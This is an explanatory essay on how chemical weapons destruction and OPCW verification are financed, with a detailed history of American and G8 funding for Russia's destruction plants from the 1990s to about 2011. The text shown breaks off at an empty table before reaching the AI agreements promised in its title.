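# Who pays when a state cannot or will not: foreign funding of chemical weapons destruction and verification, and what it suggests for AI agreements

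## Who is meant to pay under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a treaty whose 193 members have promised never to develop, make, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and to destroy any they already hold. It took effect on 29 April 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, checks that members comply.

Russia, the United States, India and South Korea declared stockpiles at the outset. *From Paper to Reality* (Kelle 2007) put their total at nearly 70,000 metric tons of chemical agent, about 40,000 of it Russian and 28,575 American. Albania and Libya declared far smaller amounts in 2003 and 2004, and Syria declared about 1,000 metric tons after it joined in 2013.

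The Chemical Weapons Convention requires a state that holds chemical weapons (a "possessor state") to pay for destroying them and for the inspectors who monitor the destruction. Every stockpile that states declared to the OPCW has now been destroyed, but other governments paid much of the cost for Russia, Albania, Libya and Syria.

### What a possessor has to do

A new member has 30 days to declare what chemical weapons it holds and where. Members originally had to destroy all of them by April 2007, ten years after the treaty took effect. They also had to destroy 1 per cent of the most dangerous category within three years, 20 per cent within five and 45 per cent within seven. Members could grant an extension, but not beyond April 2012. The OPCW's Executive Council, made up of 41 elected member states, sets the timetable for any state that joined after the original ten years.

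Under the convention, destroying a chemical weapon means converting the chemical, in an essentially irreversible way, into something useless for weapons, and making the shell or bomb unusable too. The state that possesses the weapons chooses the method, but it may not dump them at sea, bury them or burn them in open pits.

*Chemical Weapons Destruction* (2025), an OPCW leaflet, divides the permitted methods into two groups. Incineration and other high-temperature methods break the agent down, and the plant then has to clean the exhaust gases. In neutralisation, which works at low temperature, operators mix the agent with water or a caustic solution to produce a less toxic liquid called hydrolysate. That liquid needs a second treatment so that nobody can turn it back into agent and what remains is fairly harmless. Operators can burn it, feed it to microbes or lock it into bitumen.

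The OPCW's *Visit by the Chairperson of the Executive Council* (2019) describes how the American plant at Pueblo, Colorado, neutralised mustard agent, a blistering liquid. Robots took the explosives out of each shell. Machines then washed out the agent and piped it to a sealed room, where it was mixed with hot water and caustic solution. After tests confirmed that this had worked, microbes turned the neutralised liquid into brine, and the plant heated the empty shell bodies at 1,000 degrees Fahrenheit for 15 minutes. A sister plant at Blue Grass, Kentucky, instead treated the neutralised liquid with supercritical water oxidation, which uses very high heat and pressure to turn it into carbon dioxide, water and salts. The mustard in some Blue Grass shells had partly solidified with age. Machines could not drain these shells, so the plant needed a separate heated chamber to detonate them whole.

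Inspectors from the OPCW's Technical Secretariat begin at the storage site. The OPCW's *A. Declarations*, the part of the treaty's Verification Annex that covers stockpiles, gives them the right to go anywhere in the facility and choose which items to examine. They check the types and numbers of weapons against the declaration and seal the stores during the count. The state cannot predict when later inspections will happen and gets 48 hours' notice of each. At the Blue Grass depot, according to the U.S. Army's *BGCA treaty office keeps nation in compliance*, a team of about five put on protective gear, counted the munitions in each bunker and compared the totals with inventory and shipping records. Counting cannot confirm that a shell's contents match its label, so inspectors also tagged some munitions for sampling before destruction.

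A working destruction plant takes far more of the inspectors' time. The Secretariat drafts an inspection plan at least 270 days before operations start and makes a first visit at least 240 days before. Once operations start, inspectors follow the weapons from delivery to scrap, in person and with cameras and instruments. They check what arrives, what is in the holding area, what enters and leaves the process, and whether the metal parts are actually destroyed. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), whose staff escort the inspectors, described this work as running 24 hours a day, 365 days a year at Pueblo and Blue Grass, and it continued through the pandemic. This monitoring covers only declared weapons, so it does not reveal a store that the state left off its list.

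### Three bills

Destruction is by far the largest expense. American officials told the OPCW delegation at Pueblo in 2019 that their whole programme would cost about $36 billion, including $24 billion already spent at seven finished sites. The figure covers operating and dismantling the plants but excludes storage and emergency planning for nearby towns. One plant cost $1 million a day to run. Pueblo was expected to cost $5 billion in total, or roughly $6,400 for each of its 780,000 shells. A state with a few tons of agent would spend far less than the United States, but it would still have to build a plant or use someone else's.

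Under paragraph 16 of the OPCW's *Article IV*, each member "shall meet the costs of destruction of chemical weapons it is obliged to destroy", with no exception.

The verification cost is the cost of having inspectors confirm the storage and destruction of those weapons. The next sentence of paragraph 16 requires the possessor to pay this too, "unless the Executive Council decides otherwise". The Council needs a two-thirds majority of all its members, or 28 of 41 votes, for decisions of substance. Article V, paragraph 19, of the full treaty text published by the OPCW repeats both rules for the factories that made the weapons.

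That escape clause covers only verification, so the Council can excuse a state from paying for inspections, as it later did for Syria, but Article IV gives it no such power over the cost of destruction. If two states already inspect each other's destruction under an adequate agreement, the Council can limit the OPCW's inspections to what their agreement doesn't cover, and all members then share the cost of those inspections.

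Members of the OPCW argued for more than a year over what a possessor owed for inspections. The OPCW sends its inspectors and then asks the possessor to reimburse it, so members had to agree on which costs were reimbursable. Kelle reports that other members worried Russia would read an early compromise as excluding inspectors' salaries altogether. Under the settlement recorded in the OPCW's *Costs of Verification Under Articles IV and V* (1998), the daily rate for an inspector is the annual salary divided by 365. The possessor is also charged for time spent planning the inspection and writing it up, set at ten inspector-days for a storage or production site and eight for a destruction plant. Dividing by working days would have produced a higher rate (about two-thirds higher if a working year has 220 days), and the larger possessors refused it. In Kelle's account, both the United States and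 Russia tried to keep the reimbursable share as small as possible, and the membership as a whole paid the rest.

The OPCW also has a regular budget, which pays for the organisation itself. Members fund it through assessed contributions, yearly dues set on the United Nations scale, under which richer states pay most of the total. The OPCW (2025) set spending for 2026 at €82.9 million, with €80.0 million to come from dues. One chapter of this budget is called "verification costs", but it covers more than monitoring the destruction of weapons, including 210 inspections in 2026 of facilities that handle chemicals for permitted purposes.

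Possessors' reimbursements are small compared with the dues. In 2010, with large stockpiles still awaiting destruction, the OPCW expected €6.2 million from possessors and €68.0 million in dues. For 2026 it expects about €248,000 from possessors. The 2010 figure was for a full year of inspections in every possessor state, but one American destruction plant spent about as much in a week or so of operation in 2019. Excusing a poor state from paying for inspections therefore helps little if it cannot afford the plant.

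Some members also fail to pay their dues to the regular budget. A member whose arrears reach two full years of dues loses its vote, unless the other members accept that the cause is beyond its control. Even so, 32 states were behind in November 2025, and a year later the OPCW lacked a quarter of its budget, largely because of unpaid American dues, as Deutsch (2026) reported for Reuters in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*.

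None of these rules obliges one state to pay for destroying another's stockpile, so governments that do pay do so by choice. The closest is the duty to share know-how in Article IV, paragraph 12, under which members must cooperate with any state that asks for information or help on safe and efficient methods of destruction. Weapons that one state abandoned on another's soil come under a separate rule. The OPCW explains that the state that abandoned them must provide all the resources for destroying them.

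### How outside money gets in

The most direct route for foreign funding is an agreement between two governments. The donor promises money or construction work, the possessor promises access to the site, and the two agree on who manages the project. Instead of giving the possessor cash, the donor can hire and pay its own contractor and hand over a finished building or pipeline.

Negotiating such an agreement takes time, but a donor without one can work through another donor's. The Government of Canada's *UK and Canada Cooperate to Assist Russia in Destroying Chemical Weapons* (2003) announced that Canada would fund an 18-kilometre railway to carry munitions from a Russian depot to the destruction plant at Shchuch'ye, in the Urals. Canada had not yet concluded its own legal agreement with Russia, so it gave C$33 million to the United Kingdom, which managed the project under its existing treaty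 with Russia and used its main contractor, Bechtel. The same announcement noted that the Convention made Russia responsible for the cost of destroying its own weapons, so the donors did not think their funding changed that rule.

A trust fund pools money from many donors for a stated purpose. The OPCW and the United Nations each opened one for Syria in 2013, and the OPCW's *Request from the Director-General to States Parties for Voluntary Contributions* (2013) sets out the terms. The OPCW's fund paid for inspection and verification, while the UN's could support related work, including destruction. Both took 7 per cent for administration and owed donors a financial report and a progress report every year. The OPCW's fund could accept money from private donors as well as states. A small donor can contribute without a treaty or a project office, but gives up control. Under the model agreement,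 the donor pays a lump sum, and the OPCW bears no responsibility if Syrian non-cooperation or the security situation stops the work.

A fund can pay for destruction only if someone is able to carry it out, and neither organisation had a mandate to destroy weapons itself. According to the 2013 request, other states would therefore very probably have to supply equipment, technical advice and security. This help in kind, such as ships, machines and specialists, is the remaining channel, and it may be more useful than cash to a possessor with little or no chemical industry.

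### Why an outsider would pay

Governments have reason to want another state's chemical weapons destroyed, because somebody might steal them or the possessor might use them. Canada's contribution came under a programme of the G8, the group of leading industrial powers, whose stated aim was to keep such materials from terrorists. Whether that interest is strong enough to produce a payment depends on a simple calculation.

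Call the cost of destruction C. Let P be the most the possessor would spend of its own money to have the weapons destroyed, and D the most that outsiders would spend for the same result. If P is at least C, the possessor can pay alone and needs no help. If P is less than C, there is a gap of C − P, and a deal exists when

D ≥ C − P

Any payment between C − P and D leaves both sides better off than if the weapons stayed where they were.

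As a hypothetical example, suppose destruction costs $100 million, the possessor would pay $30 million, and outsiders value the result at $90 million. The possessor is $70 million short, so both sides would accept an outside contribution of between $70 million and $90 million. If outsiders valued the result at only $60 million, the weapons would not be destroyed, even though everyone involved would prefer that they were. Inspectors matter too, because outsiders would value destruction less if they could not confirm it.

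D is usually split among several governments. Suppose three states each account for $30 million of the $90 million. No two of them will cover the $70 million gap, so all three must join, and each has an incentive to hold back and hope the others will pay more. This is a large part of the case for trust funds and for arrangements like the Canadian one.

P can be the same for a government that cannot pay more and one that will not. One government may badly want to be rid of its weapons but have only $30 million to spare, while another may have plenty of money but think the job is worth only $30 million. Both leave the same gap, and the condition for a deal is identical, but the remedies are quite different. A loan would help the poor government but would not move the rich one, which might respond to diplomatic pressure or to the embarrassment of missing a treaty deadline. P can also be negative,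 because a government that still sees military value in its weapons would want more than the full cost of destruction before it gave them up.

The possessor also has a reason to lie about how much it can pay. Suppose the possessor in the example claims that it can find only $10 million. The gap then appears to be $90 million, which outsiders are just willing to cover, and the possessor saves $20 million. If it claimed $5 million, the gap would appear to be $95 million and there would be no deal. But a possessor with a fair idea of D can claim close to the lowest amount that still gets a deal.

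The possessor states also haggled over inspectors' salaries. They disputed the size of the bill, not their ability to pay it, and Kelle judged the sums almost negligible next to the cost of destruction. Poverty can hardly explain the American position, so a state's resistance to paying does not show that it is unable to pay.

Donors can check C from contractors' invoices, but they have only indirect evidence of P, such as the government's other purchases. One defence is to require the possessor to contribute a minimum share first, say $25 million. A state that could spare $30 million and was pretending otherwise must then pay or lose the offer. But an honest state with only $15 million would also lose the offer, even though the donors' $90 million could have closed the deal.

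## 1991–2001: American money for Russian chemical weapons, and Congress's freeze

The United States started paying to dismantle Soviet weapons because it feared that nobody would be left in control of them. The Soviet Union broke up within months of a failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, leaving behind about 30,000 nuclear weapons and at least 40,000 metric tons of chemical weapons. Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican, warned that people could seize, steal or sell nuclear weapons as central authority weakened. Nunn said the world was about to see either the greatest destruction of nuclear weapons in history or the greatest proliferation of nuclear, chemical and even biological weapons.

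In November 1991 Congress took up an amendment from Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar that let the Defense Department spend up to $400 million of its budget helping the Soviet Union and its successors destroy, transport, store and safeguard their weapons. The programme became known as Nunn-Lugar, or Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR). According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction*, many members of Congress first saw it as an emergency measure. By the mid-1990s its supporters also wanted it to keep weapons from terrorists. In 1996 experts told Congress that Russian nuclear and chemical sites had crumbling security and poor records of what they held.

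Congress had provided $1.5 billion for the programme by 1996, of which 5 per cent was for chemical weapons, according to *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1996), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. Defense Department officials told GAO that they considered chemical weapons a less urgent threat than nuclear ones. The programme generally bought goods and services for recipient countries instead of giving them cash.

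### The 1992 agreement and the choice of Shchuch'ye

In July 1992 the United States and Russia signed an agreement for American help in destroying Russia's chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention would not take effect for almost five years, so Russia had no duty under it to destroy the weapons or pay for their destruction. American officials hoped the aid would encourage Russia to ratify the treaty, which it did in 1997. The two governments amended the agreement each year to add that year's money, without committing the United States to a total, which limited how much Washington could owe at any one time.

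Russia kept its weapons at seven depots. About 32,500 of the 40,000 metric tons were nerve agents (sarin, soman and VX), which kill by disrupting the signals between nerves and muscles. The other 7,500 were blister agents such as mustard. Five of the depots held nerve agent, and the United States chose to build at one of them, Shchuch'ye.

The Shchuch'ye depot held about 2 million artillery shells and rocket and missile warheads, containing some 5,600 metric tons of agent, about 14 per cent of Russia's stockpile and 17 per cent of its nerve agent. In 1994 the Defense Department began planning a pilot plant there that could destroy 500 metric tons a year and that Russia could later expand to 1,200. American officials wanted to "jump start" the Russian programme by giving it one working plant whose design it could copy, and never meant to pay for destroying the whole stockpile.

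A plant for small munitions suited that purpose. The depot at Kizner stored similar shells and warheads, so Russia could reuse the design there. Three more depots held air-delivered nerve agent weapons, and the same process would work for those if engineers redesigned the machinery that opened them. Shells are also easier to steal than aerial bombs. Russia was spending its own limited funds on two plants for blister agent, so it was not funding one for nerve agent.

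Choosing Shchuch'ye also had drawbacks. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1999) noted that Washington had originally given air-delivered weapons a higher priority than the munitions there. The plant could not destroy all the nerve agent at its own depot, because 5 per cent of it was in warheads too wide for the processing lines.

### Testing the Russian method

Russia wanted to use its own two-step method, which was still unproven. Machines would extract the nerve agent from each munition and neutralise it with a chemical compound. The plant would then turn the resulting liquid into a solid waste and store it in bunkers next door.

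The Americans insisted on testing this method first. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) suggested that Congress withhold money for designing or building the plant until the two countries had agreed on the results of a joint evaluation, and Congress did so. By 1996 laboratory tests had persuaded both sides that the method worked. The second step left a "slightly dangerous" residue weighing three to seven times as much as the original agent, which at Shchuch'ye would mean roughly 16,000 to 37,000 metric tons of solid waste. But the tests showed that the process was irreversible, as the Chemical Weapons Convention requires.

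When American engineers tested the process on Russian VX, they found that the waste's flash point, the lowest temperature at which its vapour will catch fire, was about 20 degrees Fahrenheit below the cutoff for explosive waste in American fire codes. Russian engineers changed the neutralising compound, and the new waste counted as flammable rather than explosive. The two teams then needed several more months to make acceptable test quantities of the new compound. Defense Department officials admitted that they should have caught the problem in their 1996 review.

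The testing slowed the project, but finding this fault in a laboratory cost much less than finding it in a finished plant would have. The joint evaluation was also incomplete, because it approved the process for Russia's nerve agents before anyone had checked the waste from one of the main agents.

### What the auditors warned about

The Defense Department requested $104 million for the 1996 fiscal year to help destroy Russian chemical weapons. In 1995, GAO suggested cutting about $34 million because it was unclear whether the department could use all the money and how it would spend it. Congress cut $13.4 million.

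Most of the remaining money never reached the project. A law barred $60 million of CTR aid to Russia unless the president certified that Russia was keeping its international obligations on biological weapons. He could not, and officials moved the money from Russian chemical weapons to dismantling missiles and bombers in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Another $13 million went unspent because Russia held up a necessary arrangement. An American official told GAO that Russia was trying, without success, to get the United States to promise full funding and to grant it greater intellectual property rights over the destruction process. By August 1996 the Defense Department had set aside $68 million for Russian chemical weapons since 1992 but had paid out only $28 million.

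The likely cost of the plant was also unclear. In 1995 CTR officials estimated up to $900 million without site-specific data. Russian officials said it would cost less than $200 million, including the surrounding infrastructure. In 1996 GAO recommended that the Defense Department spend nothing on construction until it had a design at least one-third complete, a proper cost estimate based on that design, and a stated American share of the cost. The department agreed. By 1999 it estimated the cost at $750 million, all of which the United States would pay.

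The 1999 report also dealt with what Russia would pay. Russia had already fallen short on a second American project there, a store for nuclear material at Mayak in the Urals. The Defense Department had assumed that Russia would cover half the cost, but Russia had set aside only about $45 million through 1999, less than 14 per cent of the total funding. In April 1998 it said it could contribute nothing significant in future. The American bill rose from $275 million for the full store to $413 million for half of it.

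At Shchuch'ye, the United States had made its construction aid conditional on Russia building the gas and water lines, sewers, housing and railway that the plant needed. Russia was due to start in May 1998 but had postponed the start until June 1999, leaving three months to finish the first batch before the American contractor was supposed to arrive. Russia had also been slow to send the details of its munitions that engineers needed to design safe equipment for opening them, and it obtained the site permits a year late.

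American decisions caused some of the delay. CTR officials cut about $85 million from Shchuch'ye's planned budgets for 2000 and 2001 to help pay for Mayak, and promised to restore the money later. They also concluded from experience with American plants that testing would take longer than the agreed schedule allowed. The opening slipped by 18 months to June 2006.

The table sets out what GAO found in April 1999.

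| Item | Estimated cost | Who was expected to pay | Position in April 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot plant at Shchuch'ye | About $750 million | United States | $95 million committed by the end of 1998 |
| Utilities, housing and railway for the plant | Almost $240 million | Russia | Work had not started |
| Expansion to 1,200 metric tons a year | About $250 million | Russia | The Defense Department had no plans to help |
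| Four more nerve agent plants | Over $3 billion | Russia and other donors | Foreign aid to all Russian chemical weapons work, apart from American aid, was about $18 million |

These items total more than $4.2 billion, excluding operating costs, and the United States planned to pay about 18 per cent of that. At 500 metric tons a year, the pilot plant would need until 2017 to destroy the weapons it could handle, five years past the latest date the Convention allowed. GAO also thought Russia was unlikely to meet the deadline for the other four nerve agent depots.

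GAO suggested that Congress might require the Defense Department to name specific funding sources for the four other plants or justify the project further, but it did not ask Congress to stop the project. The department replied that this would penalise Shchuch'ye for its current problems and could discourage foreign donors. It also thought that the Russian economy might recover enough for Russia to pay. A State Department official told GAO that Russia's willingness to keep going mattered more than meeting the deadline.

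The department also told GAO that other interested governments were waiting for Russia to show commitment before they pledged anything. Russia had told GAO in 1996 that it lacked the resources and was looking for outside money, while the Defense Department was counting on the American-funded plant to draw in other donors. GAO was right that nobody had promised the money for a complete programme. But if Congress had waited for firm pledges before paying for the first plant, it too would have been waiting for someone else to commit first.

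### The two-year freeze

Congress went further than GAO had suggested. The Congressional Research Service (2001) reported that Congress refused to authorise CTR money for building the plant in fiscal years 2000 and 2001. It first refused in October 1999, six months after GAO's report, in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2000* (1999).

The opposition came from the House of Representatives. In *U.S. Reinstates Funds for Russian Chemical Demilitarization*, written for the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, Brugger reported that the House doubted that Russia could pay for its parts of the project and thought other countries were contributing too little. GAO had raised both points in a 1999 report requested by Floyd Spence and Ike Skelton, the senior Republican and Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee. The committee had told GAO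 it was worried about the plant's cost, its schedule and whether it would serve American security. That does not prove that either man pushed for the ban, but the House already had GAO's case against the project when it acted. Some members of Congress also wanted to tie aid to Russia's military and foreign policy.

By late 2001 some of the doubts had eased. According to Brugger, other countries had promised or paid more, and Russia had raised its own spending on destroying chemical weapons. President George W. Bush's administration supported the project. Lugar lobbied his counterparts in the House, where the Republican Curt Weldon and the Democrat John Spratt led the effort. On 28 December 2001 Bush signed a defence bill that allowed up to $50 million for Russian chemical weapons destruction that fiscal year.

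Construction did not begin for another 15 months. GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2006) attributed a two-year delay, from March 2001 to March 2003, to the freeze. By 2003 the department's estimate had passed $1 billion, and the expected opening had moved from 2006 to 2009. The department listed the congressional restrictions as only one of several causes of the cost increase.

### The conditions, and the power to waive them

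The 2001 law did not release the money outright. As Brugger reported them, it set six conditions:

1. Russia had to make a "full and accurate disclosure" of its chemical weapons stockpile.
2. It had to show an annual commitment to allocate at least $25 million to destroying chemical weapons.
3. It had to develop a practical plan for destroying its nerve agents.
4. It had to pass a law providing for the destruction of all its nerve agents at one site.
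5. It had to agree to destroy two particular chemical weapons facilities.
6. Other countries had to show commitment to funding and building the infrastructure that Shchuch'ye needed.

The Secretary of Defense had to certify that these conditions were met before construction money could flow.

The $25 million minimum was a weak test of Russia's willingness to pay. Russia had estimated in its own plan that destroying the whole stockpile would cost about $3.3 billion in 1995 prices. Spending $25 million a year, it would have needed 132 years. Meeting the condition could show that Russia was willing to spend something every year, but it was little evidence of whether Russia could finish.

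The single-site law addressed the largest gap in GAO's table. If Russia brought all its nerve agent to Shchuch'ye, it would not need four more plants costing over $3 billion, but it would have to move thousands of tons of it across the country and expand the Shchuch'ye plant.

American officials expected the disclosure condition to be difficult. In December 2001 GAO reached an agreement in principle with its Russian counterpart to audit the stockpile jointly. David Walker, the head of GAO, said this might help show that Russia had met one or more of the conditions, though that was not the audit's purpose. The infrastructure condition depended on other governments, so Russia could do everything asked of it and still lose the American money if they did not pay.

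Congress had been attaching conditions to this aid for years. Under the Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR) Act of 1993, the president had to certify each year that a recipient was committed to, among other things, investing in the destruction of its own weapons, forgoing military modernisation beyond its legitimate defence needs, not replacing the weapons it destroyed, helping the United States to verify the destruction, and complying with arms control agreements (U.S. Code, 2004). A separate provision in the U.S. Code blocked all CTR spending on chemical weapons destruction in Russia, including planning and design, until the president made a further certification. Terms proposed in July 1997 would have required Russia to declare its chemical weapons fully and pay enough of the plant's cost to have a "substantial stake" in it, and the two countries to agree a limit on the American contribution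 (Congressional Record, 1997).

Strict conditions can defeat the purpose of the aid. If Russia hid part of its stockpile, for example, withholding the money would leave the declared part in place as well. Congress therefore let the president waive conditions. A December 2002 law, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Cooperative Threat Reduction with States of Former Soviet Union* (2010), allowed him to waive the general conditions in the 1993 act. He had to tell Congress in writing that a waiver was important to national security, describe the activity that prevented him from certifying the country, and explain how he would press it to comply. The chemical weapons conditions had a separate waiver, which Bush used in December 2003. The Arms Control Association's *Funds OK'd for Shchuch'ye Destruction Facility* put that year's funding for the Shchuch'ye plant at $200.3 million.

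The waiver kept the project going, but it probably also weakened the conditions, because a government that expects the president to waive a requirement has less reason to meet it. The conditions still informed Congress, because the president had to state, publicly or in a classified annex, where a recipient had fallen short.

### Did the aid free Russian money for new weapons?

The requirements on military modernisation reflect an objection to the whole programme. Money is fungible, so if the United States pays for a plant that Russia would have built anyway, Russia can spend its savings on new weapons. Buying the plant directly does not prevent this. The donor can use invoices to confirm that its own money went into construction, but not to find out what Russia did with the money it saved.

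American aid could free Russian money for other purposes only to the extent that Russia spent less on destroying the weapons than it would have without the aid. If Russia would have spent $100 million on its own, for example, and cut this to $40 million when the aid arrived, it would have had $60 million more for everything else, including weapons. If it would have spent nothing, the aid could not have freed any money.

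The reply to the objection is that S was close to zero, because Russia would have left the weapons where they were. The record of the 1990s mostly supports this for nerve agent. Russia's 1995 plan called for five nerve agent plants by 2001. In 1999 the most advanced was Shchuch'ye, the one the United States was paying for, and Russia had not started the pipes and housing there. GAO reported that by March 2006, with Shchuch'ye still under construction, Russia had destroyed about 1,158 metric tons of agent, all of it blister agent. Russia was spending little on destroying nerve agent, so American money had little to replace.

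The objection was stronger for nuclear missiles and bombers. GAO found in 1996 that Russia had met its limit on these under START I, a 1991 treaty with the United States, before much aid arrived. Russia would evidently have done some of that work anyway, so aid could have replaced part of its own spending. But a Russian official told GAO that Russia had dismantled more systems in the past year with aid than in all earlier years without it. Ukraine, unlike Russia, probably could not have met its START obligations without help.

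Some evidence also suggests that Russia tried to shift its costs onto the United States. In 1998 it asked the United States to pay for a garage, a car wash and a bus station at Mayak, among other items. The Defense Department refused almost all of them but agreed to fund a fire station. Russia had earlier delayed the Shchuch'ye arrangement to seek full funding. Neither episode shows whether Russia could not pay or chose not to. GAO wrote that Russia seemed "unwilling or unable" to pay for the other plants, and did not try to determine which.

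The rise in Russian spending by 2001 is just as hard to interpret. It came while Congress was refusing to pay for construction, so the freeze may have pushed Russia to contribute more. If so, Russia could have paid more all along, which lends some support to the fungibility objection. But the Russian economy had collapsed in 1998, and a recovering government would have had more to spend whatever Congress did.

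Neither side could measure S directly. CTR officials conceded in 1996 that they lacked the data and comparison cases to assess what their chemical weapons work was achieving, and GAO did not trace any Russian savings into new weapons in its 1996 and 1999 reports. The $25 million condition gave partial protection by keeping T from falling to zero. But if Russia would otherwise have spent $100 million a year, it could have met the condition and still moved $75 million a year to its army.

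## 2002–2012: The G8 Global Partnership and the other Russian sites

Six months after Congress reopened funding for Shchuch'ye, other rich countries agreed to help pay for disposing of Russia's weapons. On 27 June 2002 the leaders of the G8 (Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Russia and the United States) met at Kananaskis in western Canada and promised to raise up to $20 billion over ten years for a programme called the Global Partnership Against the Spread of Weapons and Materials of Mass Destruction. It began in Russia, where it had four priorities: destroying chemical weapons, dismantling old nuclear submarines, disposing of plutonium and uranium from weapons, and finding other work for weapons scientists.

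### The bargain at Kananaskis

The formula became known as "10 plus 10 over 10": $10 billion from the United States and $10 billion from the others, over ten years. The American half committed Washington to little beyond what it already planned to spend. American spending on this work had grown to around $1 billion a year, according to *The G8 Global Partnership* (Akbulut 2013), and the G8 agreed to count all money paid out after the announcement, including money for existing projects that a donor expanded. Members of Congress had been asking other wealthy countries to contribute more. At Kananaskis those countries promised to do so, and in return they got some assurance that American money would continue for another decade.

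Accounts differ on whether Russia's own spending counted towards the second $10 billion. Butler's *G8 10 Plus 10 Over 10* includes Russia among the countries that would match the American half. *10 Plus 10 Over 10 Program*, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a private American foundation, describes the second half as coming from the other members of the G7, which excludes Russia. Russia pledged $2 billion on 10 January 2003, including $204 million for that year, a British minister told Parliament (Hansard, 2003). If that pledge counted, countries other than the United States and Russia had to find $8 billion instead of $10 billion.

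By mid-2003 Germany had pledged up to €1.5 billion, Italy and the European Union €1 billion each, France €750 million, Britain $750 million, Canada C$1 billion and Japan $200 million. The G8 members' first pledges, including the American one, came to about $16 billion.

In its founding statement for the Partnership, the G8 (2002) explained that the attacks of 11 September 2001 had shown that terrorists were "prepared to use any means to cause terror". Russia's chemical weapons were an obvious worry. *Kananaskis at Five*, a 2007 review of the Partnership by the Arms Control Association, gives a figure of more than four million Russian nerve agent shells. The shells were portable, their security was lax and outdated, and terrorist groups had shown strong interest in getting such weapons.

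Experts had already told Congress about the poor security in 1996. The attacks raised the amount foreign governments would pay to have the weapons destroyed (D in the condition set out earlier). In early 1999, aid for destroying Russian chemical weapons from countries other than the United States came to about $18 million. By April 2006, non-American donors had committed about $949 million, according to GAO.

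The attacks cannot explain the whole increase. In 2000, Britain had already set aside up to £12 million for chemical and biological projects in Russia. The first plant Germany helped pay for opened less than six months after Kananaskis, so most of the work on it must have come before the summit.

### The terms donors set

The G8 agreed on nine guidelines for new projects. Donors' representatives needed adequate access to the work sites, and the two sides had to agree on how to monitor the work and audit the money. Each project needed clear milestones, and donors could keep the option to suspend or end it if Russia or the contractors missed them. The recipient could use equipment from a donor only for that project and could not pass it on.

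Aid also had to be exempt from taxes and duties. If Russia charged 18 per cent on $100 million of donated equipment, the donor would have to pay another $18 million, which would go to the Russian treasury rather than the plant.

The guideline on liability required governments to protect donors, their staff and their contractors from legal claims arising from the work. A company that installs machinery for opening nerve agent shells risks an accident that kills people nearby. Without protection, a single accident could cost it far more than it earned from the contract, so it would either refuse the job or charge much more.

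The G8 also wrote that Russia kept "primary responsibility" for its own obligations. As with the Canadian railway, the donors paid without accepting that they had to.

The guidelines were not binding by themselves, but they gave each donor a starting point for negotiating its own agreement with Russia. According to NTI, President Vladimir Putin agreed to give the new donors the access, tax exemptions and liability protection that Russia already gave the United States. The Government of Canada said the common guidelines made its work easier, which is plausible, since nobody had to argue again over whether aid should be tax-free.

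The terms were harder to carry out. For more than six months after a 2004 reorganisation of the Russian government, no office could approve the tax exemptions, and shipments of American equipment stopped. Italy and Russia disagreed for years over liability. In its 2008 progress report, the G8 called site access, tax exemption and adequate information essential, but admitted there was room for improvement. G8 (2011) repeated the passage almost word for word.

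Donors had little leverage beyond withholding money. The Partnership's working group of senior diplomats, which included Russia, met four or five times a year and decided by consensus. Akbulut reports criticism that the group was largely ineffective at monitoring progress and that Russia could use the consensus rule to keep the programme focused on itself.

### Gorny and Kambarka

Russia stored its 7,500 metric tons of blister agent at Gorny, in the Saratov region on the Volga, and at Kambarka, further north-east in the Udmurt Republic. The agent was in bulk containers, unlike the nerve agent at the other five depots, so operators could drain it and pipe it into the plant without first opening hundreds of thousands of shells.

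Gorny was the first Russian destruction plant to operate. The site held 1,120 metric tons of mustard and lewisite, an arsenic-based blister agent. Destruction began in December 2002, more than two and a half years after the convention's original deadline for destroying the first 1 per cent of a stockpile, and finished in December 2005. Germany was the main foreign donor, with help from the European Union, Finland, the Netherlands and Poland.

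Kambarka held 6,360 metric tons of lewisite, more than five times the size of Gorny's stockpile. Its destruction plant opened in the month that Gorny finished and had destroyed about 3,200 metric tons by mid-2007, according to that year's G8 progress report. The Russian plan scheduled completion for 2010, but the plant finished in 2009. Germany again led the foreign donors, and the European Union, Finland, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland also contributed.

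GAO put Germany's commitment to the two plants at $233.6 million by April 2006, for equipment to build and run them. That is about $31,000 per metric ton of agent in the two depots, compared with about $191,000 for the American commitment at Shchuch'ye. The comparison favors Germany because the United States was paying for most of an entire plant and Germany for only part of two, and because opening small shells by machine is much harder than emptying tanks. Even so, the plants Germany helped fund had finished work by 2009, while Shchuch'ye had destroyed nothing before March of that year.

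The plants were useful for the convention's deadlines, but it is less clear that they were the best use of money meant to stop terrorists, since a single shell is easier to steal than agent from a bulk tank. Russia's own plan put the blister agents first, and Germany helped carry out that part.

### The later plants

Russia paid most of the cost of two nerve agent plants, Maradykovsky in the Kirov region, which was running by 2007, and Leonidovka in the Penza region, which was running by mid-2009. Each depot held 6,960 metric tons, much of it in large munitions such as aerial bombs. The only foreign help listed for the two plants in the G8's 2009 progress report was Switzerland's contribution of power lines to both.

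The order suited Russia. GAO found that Russia gave priority to large munitions because destroying them first would let it meet the convention's deadlines faster. Outsiders cared more about small shells. In the terms used earlier, P was lower for a depot like Shchuch'ye than for Leonidovka, and D was probably higher. Foreign money was most useful for the weapons that outsiders gave priority to and Russia did not, because Russia was least likely to pay for destroying those soon.

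Pochep, in the Bryansk region, had the largest stock, 7,520 metric tons of nerve agent. Italy promised to pay for much of the destruction plant there but had not done so by 2007, when Germany was planning to provide $207 million. The plant opened in November 2010 with help from Germany and Switzerland. The last plant was at Kizner, which held small munitions like those at Shchuch'ye. Canada and Britain had committed money to it by 2007, but by 2009 the G8 listed only Canada as a donor. In 2011 the G8 expected destruction to begin there that year.

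The table lists the contributors to each site, most of them taken from the G8's 2011 report. GAO counted commitments by donor, not by site, so some of the sums cover more than one plant.

| Site | Agent declared (metric tons) | Destruction | Foreign contributors | Foreign money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
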